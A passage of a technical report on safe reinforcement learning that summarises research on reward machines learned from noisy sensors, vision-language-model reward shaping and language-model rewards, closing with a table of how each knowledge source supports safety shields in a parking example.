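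Such methods also assume that the labels are correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, with a method that learns a reward machine from sensors with known error rates.

Even an accurate sensor can leave the agent unsure. In one of their examples, a robot has to collect coffee and take it to an office. Two of the grid's 108 squares have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is correct 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. Because so few squares have coffee, the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine when the sensor reports coffee is only 65%.

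The agent therefore keeps a probability for each memory state of the reward machine. After this detection, it assigns about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee". The policy receives these probabilities along with the environment's state.

To learn the machine, the program draws several definite label sequences from each uncertain one. A logic-based search then looks for a small machine that explains as many of these sequences as possible. It can leave a rare sequence unexplained if a sensor error probably caused it. Once an agent has learned one good route, it soon stops producing examples of others, so the program also generates examples from its current machine to avoid forgetting those routes.

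Many apparent contradictions are sensor errors, so the program cannot relearn the machine after each one. Instead, after each episode, it calculates the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to the actual outcome. For a successful episode, the error is 0.43 if the machine assigned success a probability of 65%, and 4.6 if it assigned 1%. When the average error passes a threshold, the program learns a new machine and keeps it only if it explains the examples better than the old one.

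Parac and colleagues also use the probabilities to shape the reward. Each memory state's potential is the number of memory states minus the fewest moves to success. The coffee machine has four states, "no coffee", "has coffee", "done" and "failed". The machine allows for the coffee and the office sharing a square, so "no coffee" and "has coffee" are both one move from success and have a potential of 3. "Done" has a potential of 4.

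The potential of an uncertain situation is the average over the memory states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent goes from being certain that it has no coffee to giving equal probabilities to "has coffee" and "done". The shaping reward is

0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15

All of this gain comes from the chance that the task is finished. If the agent were certain that it had only collected the coffee, it would receive 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as for doing nothing. The shaping therefore doesn't guide the agent towards the coffee, even though the office is in a different square and the task always takes two stages.

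"Failed" should have a potential of minus infinity, which the program replaces with a large negative number. With −100, a 1% belief in failure lowers a potential of 3 to 1.97, a loss larger than the task reward of 1. The formula also gives final states non-zero potentials, contrary to Grześ's rule, so such a loss can change which policy is best.

Parac and colleagues report that their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines, and better than agents that relied on a neural network for memory. The method assumes that every episode is correctly labelled as successful, failed or incomplete, for instance by a human supervisor. If "failed" means that the agent broke a safety rule, the method still needs examples of violations to learn what the rule forbids.

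### Potentials from images

A potential can also come from general knowledge that the agent did not collect itself. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. The designer only has to describe the goal in words. The program turns images into a potential in these steps:

1. It draws pairs of images from the agent's past experience.
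2. It asks the vision-language model which image in each pair is closer to the goal. The model can also express no preference.
3. It trains a second network to give each image a score z, so that images the model prefers get higher scores.
4. It sets the potential to 0.9/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or to zero when an episode ends.

Training models the probability of preferring one image to another as a function of the difference between their scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give a probability of 73%. These scores give potentials of 0.658 and 0.45, and with γ = 0.95 the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.175 for moving from the second image to the first. The potential is always below 0.9, so it cannot outweigh the task reward of 1. As the agent reaches new situations, the program collects more comparisons, retrains the network and recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps.

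The researchers tested the method on seven simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or a microwave door. They used small vision-language models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and trained five agents per method and task. Agents without shaping often never reached the goal. Shaping improved learning on all seven tasks, although only slightly on two. On the button-pressing task, agents also learned faster with shaping than with a hand-designed reward with access to the objects' exact positions.

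These gains did not require very accurate comparisons. The vision-language model's answers matched the true distances in 59% of pairs for the button task and 75% for the microwave. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On the drawer and door tasks, where shaping helped only slightly, the model scored 48% and 49%. In the tasks that used the larger model, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

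To test the effect of wrong answers, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers at a fixed rate. Over 20 runs on the door task, shaping clearly sped up learning when at least 60% of answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, agents tended to start worse than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped agents, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

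None of these tasks had a safety constraint. A vision-language model might rate an image as close to the goal even if the robot got there by breaking a rule.

### Rewards from language models

The same model answers are much riskier when they define the reward. The image study included RL-VLM-F, which trains a similar scoring network but adds the score directly to the task reward. It helped about as much as potential-based shaping on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, stove and light-switch tasks, it hindered learning a good policy because mistakes in the comparisons rewarded the wrong behaviour.

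The image study also summarises a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues of several ways to get rewards from language models. Each had a different weakness:

- Rewards based on the similarity between a situation and a description of the goal did not match the real objective well.
- Reward functions that the language model wrote as program code matched it better, but only where the environment had a useful symbolic description for the code to refer to.
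- Asking the language model for a numerical reward worked poorly in complex environments.
- Rewards trained on the model's preferences worked best, but they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

Klissarov and colleagues also found that language models did not reliably predict how an environment would respond to an action without prior training on that environment. This is a serious weakness when a language model sets a safety penalty, because the model can identify the right danger and still set the penalty too low to keep the agent away from it.

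### What each source of knowledge supports

The table shows these methods applied to the parking example, with hand-written models for comparison. The car may break the rule in at most 0.5% of episodes, and rolling onto the ramp with the gate closed carries a 1% risk.

| Source of knowledge | What it supports | Effect on the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written list of everything that can happen | A guarantee of no violations from the first step | The shield always blocks the ramp while the gate is closed |
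| Known transition probabilities | A guaranteed limit on risk from the first step | The shield blocks the ramp because 1% is above the limit |
| Counted transitions | A statistical bound after enough visits | The shield blocks the ramp once the data contain enough failures |
| Learned risk estimates | The correct limit in the long run | The shield blocks the ramp after at least two violations by the car |
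| Learned automaton | Memory and faster learning | The car can learn that the gate must open first, from episodes that ended in a violation |
| Comparisons of images | Faster learning only | The car may find the exit sooner, with or without breaking the rule |

The designer needs to know only that the sensor can fail to use the approach in the first row, yet it protects the car better than data from 1,500 recorded attempts would. Data on probabilities become useful when the designer accepts some risk. If the limit were 2% instead of 0.5%, the hand-written list would still block the ramp, but a shield with accurate probabilities could let the car use it.
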